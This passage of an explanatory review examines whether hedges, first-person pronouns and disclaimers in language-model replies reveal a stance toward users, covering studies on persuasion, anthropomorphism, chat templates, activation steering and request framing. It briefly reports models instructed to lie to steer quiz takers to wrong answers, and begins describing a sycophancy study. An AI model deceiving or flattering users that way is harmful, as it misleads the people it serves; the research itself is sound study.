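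GPT-4-Turbo used tentative words at almost the same rate as people, and Mistral-7B used them about 40% more. But in a study of persuasion, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models. Participants took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for being the most persuasive, or a model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one experiment and DeepSeek v3 in a later one, both from late 2024.

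The instructions probably explain part of that gap. Liu and colleagues told the models to be casual and concise, make the occasional typo, lie when the task required it, and never add disclaimers or apologies. Such instructions leave little reason for words like "perhaps". The human persuaders' extra hedges are harder to explain. About a third of the questions were forecasts that nobody could answer for certain, but on trivia questions the persuaders had the correct answer in front of them, so they weren't hedging out of ignorance. Some people may hedge out of habit, or because they feel awkward about pushing a stranger.

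The two studies also counted different words. The persuasion study's list of hedges includes "should", "would" and "about" but not "I think". In the reply "I think you should call her today", "should" would count as a hedge, but "I think", which most readers would recognise as the hedge, would not.

The lists of emphatic words have similar problems. Liu and colleagues distinguish boosters, such as "really", from *maximizers*, which mark the top of a scale, such as "completely". Their maximizer list leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the sample chats. Their booster list includes "right", so it would count a message in which Claude wrote "right" to mean "yes". They acknowledge that this made the booster list unreliable.

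Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. A persuader's rate of hedging didn't detectably predict how often people complied. The rate of maximizers did, and it statistically accounted for part of Claude's advantage. However, it might also reflect some other feature of Claude's messages, which were about five times as long as the human ones.

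### Why "I" needed its own count

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how often models behave in ways that might make them seem human. They drew up a list of 14 behaviours in four groups:

- claims of personhood: sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, and first-person pronouns;
- expressions of internal states: desires, emotions and agency;
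- claims of a body: having one, moving it, and sensing with it;
- relationship-building: empathy, validation of the user's feelings, relating to the user's experiences, and explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user.

One study tested four models from mid-2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another copy of Gemini played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each model, about subjects such as burnout, networking and a friend's birthday present. Three language models then checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a program searched the replies for first-person pronouns.

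The four models had similar profiles. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Pronouns were so much more common than the other personhood claims that Ibrahim and colleagues also drew their charts without pronouns to make the other claims easier to see. "I can help you plan it" and "I loved swimming as a child" each contain one "I", but only the second implies that the speaker has lived a human life. If a model stopped making statements like the second, its pronoun count would hardly change.

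GPT-4o used slightly more first-person pronouns when the simulated user was sceptical and kept challenging it, and did slightly more relationship-building when the user sought emotional support. These were exploratory tests on one model, but they suggest that an investigator who sees "I" become more frequent should check whether the user had started to argue.

Models may also pick up the user's style. Saha and colleagues compared the pattern of function words in each post and its reply, and GPT-4-Turbo's replies matched the posts more closely (0.77) than people's did (0.71). Some of that difference could come from length. GPT-4-Turbo's replies averaged 160 words and people's 77, and word rates vary more in short texts, which makes a close match less likely.

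A single reply can also give the wrong impression of a model. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second turn or later. Once a model had shown one of these behaviours, it was more likely to show others in its next reply. Studies that collect only one reply per post, such as the forum comparison, can't detect these changes.

Judging meaning instead of counting words is difficult because people often disagree about meaning. Ibrahim and colleagues had three people rate each of 924 exchanges and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha was 0.62 for claims of a personal history, but only 0.27 for validation and 0.11 for empathy, the two behaviours that bear most directly on a model's stance toward its user. The judge models agreed with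 people about as well as people agreed with each other, so their agreement on empathy was also low.

### What a rewrite does to the author's style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of a person's style remains after a model rewrites their text. The researchers took texts by writers whose personality, age, gender or other traits were known, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them, with instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The meaning changed little. They then tested whether classifiers trained on the original texts to predict the writers' traits could still do so from the polished versions.

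The classifiers did worse on every trait. Sourati and colleagues report F1, which measures how well a classifier finds the members of a group without including too many others. The maximum is 1. For personality, average F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Random guessing scored 0.514, so the classifiers' advantage over guessing shrank by about 39%. For age group, F1 fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 for guessing.

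The rewriting may not have destroyed the information. The classifiers had learned from people's unedited prose, and one trained on rewritten examples might recover some of what they missed. But someone who applies markers from human psychology to model text is, like those classifiers, relying on patterns found in people's own language.

After GPT-3.5 rewrote a text, the classifiers also more often overestimated the writer's age and underestimated their extraversion and empathy. A friendly message can therefore seem colder after a model polishes it, even though the writer's feelings haven't changed.

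Rewriting affected some markers more than others. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations, and rewriting reduced the gap to 0.09. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words barely changed, from 0.190 to 0.199. Sourati and colleagues count the link between extraversion and pronouns among those that weakened, because it was no longer statistically significant after rewriting. But the correlation was already small, and it only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

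Wording that a model has edited is therefore weaker evidence about whoever wrote the first draft. This applies to users who polish their messages with a model. It would also apply to a chat service that had one model draft a reply and another edit it, since the markers would partly reflect the editor.

Rewriting also usually made texts more alike, reducing the variation in their complexity by 21% to 50% where the reduction was significant. Saha and colleagues found similar uniformity in replies that GPT-4-Turbo wrote from scratch, which were 57% closer to the average reply than people's were. Uniformity can help an investigator, because an unusual reply stands out more when the others are alike. But the investigator has to compare it with the same model's other replies, not a human norm.

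### How readers take human-like wording

To check that their 14 behaviours matter to real users, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Participants rated the first version more human-like, with an average of 4 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the second. The versions differed in many ways at once, so the result doesn't show how much pronouns contributed. The ratings also measure users' impressions, which can change without any change in a model's attitude.

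People can't always tell from the wording who is writing. In the quiz study, 91% of those who chatted with Claude recognized it as an AI, but 51% of those who chatted with a person also thought they were talking to an AI. The people who made this mistake complied with their persuader about as often as those who guessed correctly.

Sounding human doesn't necessarily please users. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a measure of human-like tone called HumT. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said":

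$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

Here *s* is the first 300 characters of the text, and each probability is the average of 100 calculations. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people usually say it, while computer code gets a negative one. Scores tend to rise with frequent pronouns, especially "I", and warm language, and to fall with long words, long sentences and an analytical style.

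Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to several large collections of paired replies in which someone had marked the reply they preferred. Many of the replies came from 2023 models. In every collection, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. The largest gap was 4%, in a collection with many questions about values and controversial issues. But for greetings, the preferred replies were slightly more human-like, though that difference could be due to chance.

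Users may have been choosing replies for their content rather than their tone. In one pair, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. One model replied only that it could help, while the other explained how to do it. The user preferred the explanation, which also had the lower HumT score. Replies that are mostly pleasantries tend to lose these comparisons because they contain less information.

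In a further experiment that came closer to isolating tone, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to sound less human, using 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred one had the lower score. Raters preferred the less human-like version for 40% of prompts and the original model for 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some raters liked the original's friendliness, while others objected to an AI implying it was sorry when it couldn't feel anything.

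HumT also shows how a count of "I" can mislead. In one set of mathematics problems that developers use to test models, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, presumably because the two groups came from different sources with different styles. A program that learned to reject answers containing "I" would score very well on this test without doing any mathematics.

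HumT and the theory of verbal immediacy conflict over hedges. For Wiener and Mehrabian, a "maybe" makes a reply less immediate, but it can also make the reply sound more like a friend. Cheng and colleagues give examples from earlier research on human-like language, in which "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" is low in human-like tone and "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" is high. They also found that human-like tone correlated strongly (0.87) with social closeness, which they scored by comparing "My friend said" and similar phrases with "The stranger said". GPT-2 produced both scores, which may have inflated the correlation.

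### Hedges as courtesy

The best-known explanation of why people soften what they say comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They argue that everyone has two social needs, which they call *face*. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Advice, requests and criticism threaten one or both, so speakers choose wording that reduces the threat.

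Brown and Levinson describe how serious a threat is with a simple sum:

$$W = D + P + R$$

*W* is the weight of the threat. *D* is the social distance between speaker and listener, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much the act imposes in that culture. A polite speaker takes more trouble when the weight is greater. A person might say "Call her" to a sister, but "You might perhaps think about calling her" to a new colleague.

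Someone who sees only the hedge can at best estimate the combined effect of social distance, the listener's power and the delicacy of the subject. The speaker may feel distant from the listener, but may equally be deferring to someone powerful or raising a delicate subject with a close friend. Coldness toward the listener isn't one of the three factors.

The two replies about the estranged friend fit the theory well. "People in this position may find it useful to call" leaves out "I" and "you", presents the advice as a general rule and softens it with "may". Brown and Levinson list all three as forms of *negative politeness*, which protects the listener's freedom to decide. They classify offers such as "I can help you plan it" as *positive politeness*, because they show interest in what the listener wants. On this account, the impersonal reply might be as considerate as the warm one, though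 many readers would still find it stiff.

In *Comparing Human and LLM Politeness Strategies in Free Production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found that models relied heavily on negative politeness, the more reserved kind of courtesy that includes hedging, even in positive situations, where people would more often build rapport. Human judges still tended to prefer the models' replies in open-ended tasks. Frequent hedging might therefore reflect how a model usually writes rather than its stance toward a particular user.

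### Hedges as openness

A hedge can also show willingness to hear the other side. In *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues had people rate how open replies to opposing opinions seemed, then used the ratings to build a scoring program. Hedges and acknowledgements such as "I see your point" raise the score. Negations lower it, as do explanatory words such as "because", which can sound like lecturing.

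GPT-4-Turbo's forum replies would probably do well on such a score even though they hedged no more than people's. They had about half as many negations and 47% fewer words about causes. They also took sides less often on questions such as whether a medication is worth trying. Readers might find this open-minded or evasive, depending on whether they want to weigh up the options or get a recommendation.

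Receptiveness describes how open a reply seems in a disagreement. A model can seem receptive because raters rewarded agreeable wording in training, even if it would not change its answer when the user gives a good reason. An investigator can give the model such a reason and see whether its answer changes.

### What would separate the readings

The "may" in "People in this position may find it useful to call" could signal distance, courtesy, openness or doubt. Each reading implies something different about what else we should find in the model's replies.

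| Reading of the hedge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The reply ignores details the user gave and stays impersonal after a request for a direct answer | The rest of the reply is specific and offers help |
| Courtesy | Hedges appear on advice and criticism but not on plain facts, and increase with delicate subjects | Hedges are just as common on facts that nobody could mind hearing |
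| Openness | The reply acknowledges the user's view, and the model changes its answer when given a good reason | The answer never changes, however good the reason |
| Doubt | Hedges increase on questions the model often gets wrong, and decrease when the user supplies missing facts | Hedges are as common on questions it always gets right |

More than one reading can be correct, since a considerate adviser may also be unsure. If the user adds that the friend has written to say she would love a call, a model that used "may" out of doubt has much less reason to use it. If "may" still appears as often over many replies, doubt becomes a less likely explanation, and the investigator can check whether the replies use the new information. A reply that mentions the friend's message and suggests what to say is hard to read as distant, even if it still begins with "You may want to".

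## How training and formatting set a model's "I" and its disclaimers

When a chat model writes "As an AI, I don't have feelings", it might be repeating a stock phrase from its training, or one that the formatting of the conversation brings out, rather than describing itself. If so, counting such sentences measures the training or the formatting rather than an attitude to the user. Three studies from 2026 tested how far training, formatting and written instructions can change a model's "I" and its disclaimers.

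### Where the first person comes from

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced models' statements about themselves back through their training. This is only possible with models whose developers have published intermediate versions and training text. Šekrst used Pythia, a 410-million-parameter base model whose training text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, and OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model whose training text includes some such transcripts.

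The models continued short texts about ten statements, most of them about an inner life, such as "I am conscious". Each statement appeared in five settings, including a plain question, a story about a chatbot, and a sentence reporting what "the model" said. Šekrst collected 25 continuations for each combination of statement and setting at 34 points in Pythia's training, for a total of 42,500.

Only 62 of these (0.15%) contained a first-person statement such as "I am an AI", and Šekrst read them all and judged them accidental. Third-person mentions, such as "the chatbot replied", were about 125 times as common. When asked "Are you conscious?", Pythia tended to write as a human, for example someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

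Two of the settings already mentioned a chatbot or a model, which probably increased the third-person mentions. About a third of the continuations came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when Pythia had seen very little text. But even if all 62 first-person statements came from later in training, they would make up only 0.23% of the later continuations.

OLMo's developers also released its post-trained versions. The first came from *supervised fine-tuning* on example dialogues, and the second from preference training on raters' choices. Šekrst ran each version both with its chat template and with plain text.

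| | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person AI statements, plain text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| First-person AI statements, chat template | not run | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| First-person statements per third-person mention, plain text | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| First-person statements per third-person mention, chat template | not run | 2.34 | 2.42 | 1.95 |

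The base version mostly described AIs in the third person, while the released model with its template mostly wrote as an AI. Post-training roughly tripled or quadrupled the rate of first-person statements, but with plain text, every version still mentioned AIs in the third person more often than it wrote as an AI. Adding the template raised the first-person rate another four- to sevenfold.

The phrase "as an AI language model" is far more frequent in fine-tuning data than in pretraining data, which points to fine-tuning as its source. It never occurs in Pythia's 383 billion tokens of training text. It occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens in OLMo's fine-tuning dialogues, compared with 0.28 times per billion in a collection close to the one OLMo's developers used for pretraining. The dialogues contain about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in pretraining.

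Šekrst also measured how likely OLMo was to finish "As an AI language model, I don't have" with each of six words. The base version gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.1%, much as one would expect, since people write "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings". After fine-tuning, "opinions" had 30%, "feelings" 25% and "access" 24%. The denial of feelings may be the disclaimer most likely to strike a user as cold.

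Fine-tuning may also have changed whose feelings OLMo tends to write about. Šekrst compared ten pairs of sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today", though some pairs contrasted "I" with a dog or a rock instead. On average, the base version gave each token in the "I" sentences about 16% more probability than each token in the others, while the fine-tuned version gave each about 30% less. This may be because people who write assistant dialogues pay more attention to the user's feelings than to the assistant's. If so, that could help explain why the models in the forum study by Saha and colleagues used less "I" and more "you" than people did. But the frequencies of the individual phrases didn't match the changes pair by pair, and Šekrst draws no conclusion.

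Even after post-training, "I" doesn't reliably refer to the model. When Šekrst asked the released OLMo for diary entries "as yourself", 24 of the 25 described a human's day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park.

### What the chat template adds

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested the chat template on eight pairs of open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Each pair was a base model and its post-trained version, the *instruct* model. The base model received its prompts as plain text, and the instruct model received them both as plain text and in its chat template. Comparing the two models on plain text isolates the effect of post-training, and comparing the instruct model's two sets of replies isolates the effect of the template.

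There were ten prompts of each of four kinds:

- questions about the model itself, such as what is happening computationally as it writes;
- unusual requests, such as explaining what it is to aliens who have no concept of software;
- invitations to write anything;
- factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works.

Maczan collected ten replies to every prompt in each condition, 9,600 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer and whether it claimed felt experience, as in "I feel" or "I wonder". It also rated, from 0 to 2, how much the replying model referred to itself. The table shows the averages for questions about that model.

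| | Base model | Instruct model, plain text | Instruct model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies claiming felt experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

Adding the template raised disclaimers and lowered claims of felt experience in all eight instruct models. Maczan compares the template to a switch, which fits the claims of felt experience because they almost disappear. Disclaimers change more gradually, with post-training adding 24 percentage points and the template adding 17. The experiment didn't test base models with the template, so it doesn't show how the formatting would affect a model never trained on it.

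When asked with the chat template what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B replied that it had no feelings or personal experiences. Without the template, it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me". Both replies contain first-person pronouns, so counting pronouns could easily miss the change.

The template's effect also depended on the kind of prompt. It raised the self-reference score from 0.61 to 1.58 on the unusual requests and from 0.09 to 0.63 when the model could write anything. On factual questions the score was close to zero in every condition. None of the four kinds of prompt asked for personal advice, such as whether to call an estranged friend, so the template's effect on the "I" in "I can help you plan it" is unknown.

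Šekrst found a similar pattern in OLMo. When the released model received the plain questions without the template, denials fell from 58.8% to 36.0% and assertions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. These labels are rough because a program assigned them by looking for words such as "no" and "yes".

Chat services normally apply the template every time, so a missing template is unlikely to explain why a model sounds colder one day than the next. Researchers are more likely to be misled. If they run one model with its template and another without, they may mistake a difference in formatting for a difference between the models.

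Maczan's disclaimer labels are probably reliable. A human annotator checked 87 replies and agreed with the judge about every disclaimer, which is plausible because the phrases are easy to recognise. But Maczan used only one annotator and reports no agreement figure for claims of felt experience. The models are about two years old and have at most 9 billion parameters. The percentages may be quite different for current commercial models, which are larger and have had much more post-training.

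### Steering the disclaimers

Maczan then tried to produce the template's effect by changing the network directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. In three of the instruct models, Maczan took the average activations of a middle layer when the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average when it wasn't:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{disclaiming}} - \bar{h}_{\text{not disclaiming}}$$

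The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If it has something to do with disclaimers, adding it while the model writes should produce more of them, and subtracting it should produce fewer:

$$h' = h \pm 2v$$

Here *h* stands for the layer's normal activations and *h′* for the altered ones. Maczan made this change at every token the model generated. The table gives the share of replies with a disclaimer.

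| Model | Plain text | Plain text, *v* added | Template | Template, *v* added | Template, *v* subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

With plain text, adding *v* to the activations made each model give disclaimers at least as often as it did with the template. Changing the activations can therefore replace the template for producing disclaimers. Maczan didn't trace the template's effect on the network, so the template may produce them in a different way.

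Any large disturbance might change what a model writes, so Maczan also tried a random direction of the same length as *v*. It had little effect on Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered disclaimers by 25 points, whereas subtracting *v* had lowered them by only 10. The fall after subtracting *v* is therefore poor evidence that *v* is specifically related to disclaimers in Qwen. The 30-point rise after adding *v* is better evidence, because the random direction lowered the rate. Maczan has no explanation for the random direction's effect in Qwen. Trying many random directions would show whether this one was unusual.

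The method also works only within a narrow range of strengths. Adding *v* once instead of twice barely changed the disclaimers. Adding or subtracting three times *v* made 15% of the replies incoherent, and six times *v* made all of them incoherent. Maczan chose the strength by looking for the largest effect that left the text readable, so the table shows the method at its best.

Disclaimers and claims of felt experience don't appear to be opposite ends of a single scale. Maczan computed a second direction for claims of felt experience and measured its cosine with the disclaimer direction, which would be close to −1 if the two were opposites. It was between 0.17 and 0.44. Subtracting the disclaimer direction reduced disclaimers but had little effect on claims of felt experience. A drop in a model's disclaimers is therefore not by itself a reason to expect it to start claiming feelings.

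Maczan found *v* by sorting text into disclaimers and everything else, so it may represent only that the model is about to write a disclaimer, not something like reserve toward the user. Šekrst raises this objection to a similar experiment on claims of consciousness. To show that a statement depends on the state it describes, researchers would have to identify that state without relying on the statement, then change the state while keeping the prompt fixed.

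### Rules that developers write

A developer can stop a model from using the first person without retraining it. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 thirty programming tasks, each followed by a short message from the user. The model did every task 13 times with no instructions about style and 13 times under seven rules that banned the first person, expressions of feeling, hedges, stated preferences, references to earlier parts of the conversation, chatty phrasing, and pleasantries. For example, "Let me read the file" became "Reading the file."

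A program then counted the banned features. First-person pronouns fell from 735 to 1, hedges from 116 to 23, and all the features together from 1,233 to 33. The replies were 49% shorter, which would have reduced the counts, but the rate per word still fell by about 95% overall and about 60% for hedges. Many of the remaining hedges described what code might do, as in "could be shorter".

Miller didn't test another instruction for comparison, such as to be brief, so we can't tell how much of the change depended on these particular rules. The rules also told the model to express doubt without hedging, for example by writing "unverified", so a reply could follow them and still take the same position as a heavily hedged one. The study didn't assess whether the replies were correct or complete, so it doesn't show whether the model put less effort into them.

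Developers also write rules for use in training. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version, which set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explains that it designs the model to play only one participant in a conversation, the assistant. Many instructions in that version are *guidelines*, which a user can override without saying so. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, overrides the guideline against swearing. A change in a model's tone after a user's message may therefore be what its developers intended.

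In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect people's agency, and show care. The update also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under the honesty value, models should be truthful about their uncertainty, so a model that follows the new version has a reason to hedge that is unrelated to the user.

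Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that "love humanity" and "be curious" had sections of their own in the earlier version but not in the later one. He objects to OpenAI treating them as style guidance, because loving humanity isn't a style. Training a model on such a rule might change its wording, how much it does for people, or both, but markers such as pronouns and hedges would reveal only the change in wording.

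The Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely models follow the spec. Before attributing a change in a model's hedging to the spec's 2026 update, an investigator would need to know whether OpenAI had trained that model on the new version.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. Šekrst reports that Anthropic uses it to express uncertainty about whether Claude is conscious, and asks Claude to do the same rather than assert or deny it. OLMo had no such instruction, and only 12 of the released model's 1,250 continuations contained a hedge within the first 300 characters. If a user asks both models whether they have feelings, Claude might answer "I'm not sure" and OLMo might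 answer "No". That difference in hedging might only reflect what each developer asked for.

### Markers as signs of a trained persona

This could be an argument for using markers. If training sets a model's wording, the wording should be a good sign of how developers trained the model, and therefore of its persona. Šekrst rejects models' self-descriptions as evidence about their inner states but regards them as excellent evidence of where they came from.

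Some of these differences are large enough that a single reply is informative. First-person AI statements were about 19 times as common in the released OLMo with its template as in the base version. If an investigator knows that one of these two produced a text, finding such a statement multiplies the odds that it was the released model by about 19. No marker of human lying shifts the odds nearly as much. Other differences are much smaller and would require many replies. In Maczan's averages, a disclaimer multiplies the odds that a template was present by only about 1.5.

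A large sample doesn't help without a baseline for the same model. Gemma without a template and Llama with one both disclaimed in 52% of their replies. The investigator therefore has to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts, with the same template and hidden instructions. If the markers still differ reliably, the versions differ in persona, meaning how they present themselves to users. That finding may be useful to someone checking whether an update has changed a companion app.

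Counting how often a model calls itself an AI can miss changes in what it claims about itself. OLMo made first-person AI statements at nearly the same rate after fine-tuning (31.1%), after preference training (33.5%) and on release (33.8%). But when it was asked directly, its "yes" answers fell from 25.2% to 12.4% to 8.0% over the same stages.

An outsider also can't tell from markers how a persona came about. The model in Miller's experiment lost nearly every "I" without any change to its network. If a service stops saying "I", a user can't tell whether the company retrained the model or edited its hidden instructions.

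A model's warm persona isn't enough to show that it has a warm attitude to its user. Training produced the wording, but that doesn't rule out such an attitude. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, and we still take what they say as evidence of how they feel. Šekrst answers that we have independent evidence that people's reports depend on their states. For example, what people say they perceive changes with the strength of the stimulus. There is no comparable evidence linking OLMo's disclaimers to a state they describe. The raters who help to train a model see only its text, so they would reward a friendly reply equally whether or not anything in the network corresponded to friendliness.

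Training could still link warm wording to helpful behaviour, because raters may reward both together. If it did, the wording would help predict how much a model does for its user, whether or not it reflected a stance toward the user. One way to check would be to repeat Miller's experiment and grade the solutions. If Claude solved the tasks equally well without "I" or pleasantries, their absence wouldn't indicate less effort.

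## Experiments that change how the question is put

Users' requests can change a model's wording, just as developers' rules can. A user who asks "Should I call her?" wants a recommendation, while one who asks "What do psychologists say about contacting old friends?" wants a report. A model that answers the first with "I think you should" and the second with "Research shows" is doing what each user asked. Several research groups have measured this effect by keeping the topic the same and changing the request, the person under discussion, the user's mood or the role the user plays.

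### Opinions with and without "I think"

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, gave eight models 104 questions and claims. Some concerned policy, value or taste, such as whether freedom is more important than security. Others were textbook facts, such as why enzymes speed up reactions, or scientific claims that look settled but aren't. Liu and Ren placed each item, with its wording unchanged, in five different requests.

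| Request | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The model's "take" on the question |
| Expert | What "mainstream academic or expert opinion" holds |
| Personal | The model's "personal position", as an agent with its own views |
| Survey | A map of the range of existing opinions |
| Challenge | Whether the model agrees with the user that the answer is fairly clear-cut |

Each model answered all 520 prompts once, each in a new conversation and in no more than 150 words of plain prose. Liu and Ren then scored the replies in several ways, two of which matter most here. The *attribution rate* is a word-count score. It measures how often a reply attributes views to the model itself rather than to other people:

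$$\text{attribution rate} = \frac{\text{self-attributions}}{\text{self-attributions} + \text{third-party attributions}}$$

A program finds the attributions by searching for 15 first-person phrases, such as "I think" and "in my view", and 15 third-party ones, such as "research shows" and "some argue".

*Stance content density* is a judged score. Two language models label every sentence as opinion, factual or filler, where "factual" includes reports of other people's views:

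$$\text{stance content density} = \frac{\text{opinion sentences}}{\text{opinion sentences} + \text{factual sentences}}$$

If the judges disagree about a sentence, it drops out of the calculation along with the filler.

Suppose a model writes the following six sentences about the estranged friend.

| Sentence | Attribution | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Research shows that old friends usually welcome a call. | Third party | Factual |
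| Some argue that friendships rarely recover from a long silence. | Third party | Factual |
| Calling is still worth the risk. | None | Opinion |
| A short message is the kindest way to begin. | None | Opinion |
| I think the apology can wait. | Self | Opinion |
| Every friendship is different. | None | Filler |

The reply has one self-attribution and two third-party attributions, so its attribution rate is 1/3 (0.33). It has three opinion sentences and two factual ones, so its stance content density is 3/5 (0.6). Deleting "I think" lowers the attribution rate to 0, but the density should stay at 0.6 because the model still recommends leaving the apology for later. Adding "I think" to all three opinion sentences would raise the attribution rate to 0.6 without adding any opinions.

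The models' replies to the neutral request looked much like the version without "I think". Most models had an attribution rate near zero, meaning they seldom marked opinions as their own, yet 27% to 48% of their scored sentences stated a position. Opinions were to be expected, since the request asked for the model's "take". A program that searched for "I think" would have missed most of these opinions and might have classed the replies as evasive.

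Both scores were highest for the personal request and nearly as high for the challenge. Three of the models stated more opinions when challenged than when the user politely asked for their position. Both scores fell to almost nothing when the user asked for expert opinion or a range of opinions. A reply that lists several views and favours none may therefore be what the user wanted, so an investigator has to read the request before calling the reply evasive.

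### How the two scores can disagree and still move together

Liu and Ren also calculated how much each score rose from the expert request to the personal one. This keeps a model that says "I think" in every reply from looking unusually responsive.

| Model | Rise in attribution rate | Rise in stance content density |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.552 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.982 | 0.539 |
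| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.975 | 0.523 |
| GLM-5 | 0.910 | 0.393 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.636 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.571 | 0.382 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.471 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.438 | 0.225 |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places, and the rank correlation is 0.95. This seems to contradict the finding that "I think" is a poor guide to whether a reply contains opinions.

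Both can be true because the correlation describes how much the models *change* between two requests, while the gap between the scores describes their *level* under a third. For example, two models might both give their "take" without ever writing "I think". When a user asks for their personal position, one writes "I think" constantly and takes a side in most sentences, while the other does a little of each. The two scores would then rise together across the models, even though "I think" was useless for finding opinions in their replies to the neutral request.

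A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Next had similar rises in attribution rate, but Qwen's rise in stance content density was more than twice Gemini's. With only eight models, the correlation is uncertain too.

Some of the agreement between the scores may come from the way Liu and Ren built the test. The expert request contains the word "mainstream", which is on the list of third-party phrases. The personal request asks for the model's "personal position", and "my position" is on the first-person list. A model could therefore raise or lower its attribution rate by repeating the user's words. Liu and Ren also told the judges to label a sentence as opinion only if the writer's own viewpoint was clearly in the foreground. The phrase "I think" might have led judges to apply that label, which would link the two scores. If it did, the judges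 would also have missed some opinions without such markers, and the true share of opinion sentences in the neutral replies would be higher than 27% to 48%.

The phrase lists are crude. GLM-5 began one reply to a challenge with "I disagree", which is on neither list. "Many people" is on the third-party list, so "many people live alone" would count as an attribution. A reply with no listed phrase has no attribution rate, and Liu and Ren leave it out of the average. The therapy score for psychological distance leaves out impersonal replies in the same way.

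A more basic weakness of stance content density is that nobody compared the judges' labels with human ones. Liu and Ren also didn't record how often the two judges disagreed. One judge was a Gemini model, and three of the eight models it judged also came from Google. Each model answered each prompt only once, so part of any difference could be chance. Separate results for each type of item would show whether the models wrongly offered opinions about enzymes, but Liu and Ren don't give them.

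Changing the request could affect a model's position as well as its wording. One of the judges labelled the overall position of each reply as positive, negative, neutral or absent. Liu and Ren compared these labels across the neutral, personal and challenge requests, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.22 and 0.49, so a single reply is weak evidence of what a model would say if the user put the question another way. These low scores don't mean that the models often contradicted themselves, because moving from a balanced position to a favourable one also lowers the score.

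### Judging the user or a stranger

The wording of a request can also change whether the model is judging the user or someone else. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, and 400 posts that expressed an unpopular opinion. They sent each post in two versions. One asked for comments on an unnamed narrator's actions or an anonymous user's opinion. The other was the post by itself, as if the user had written it.

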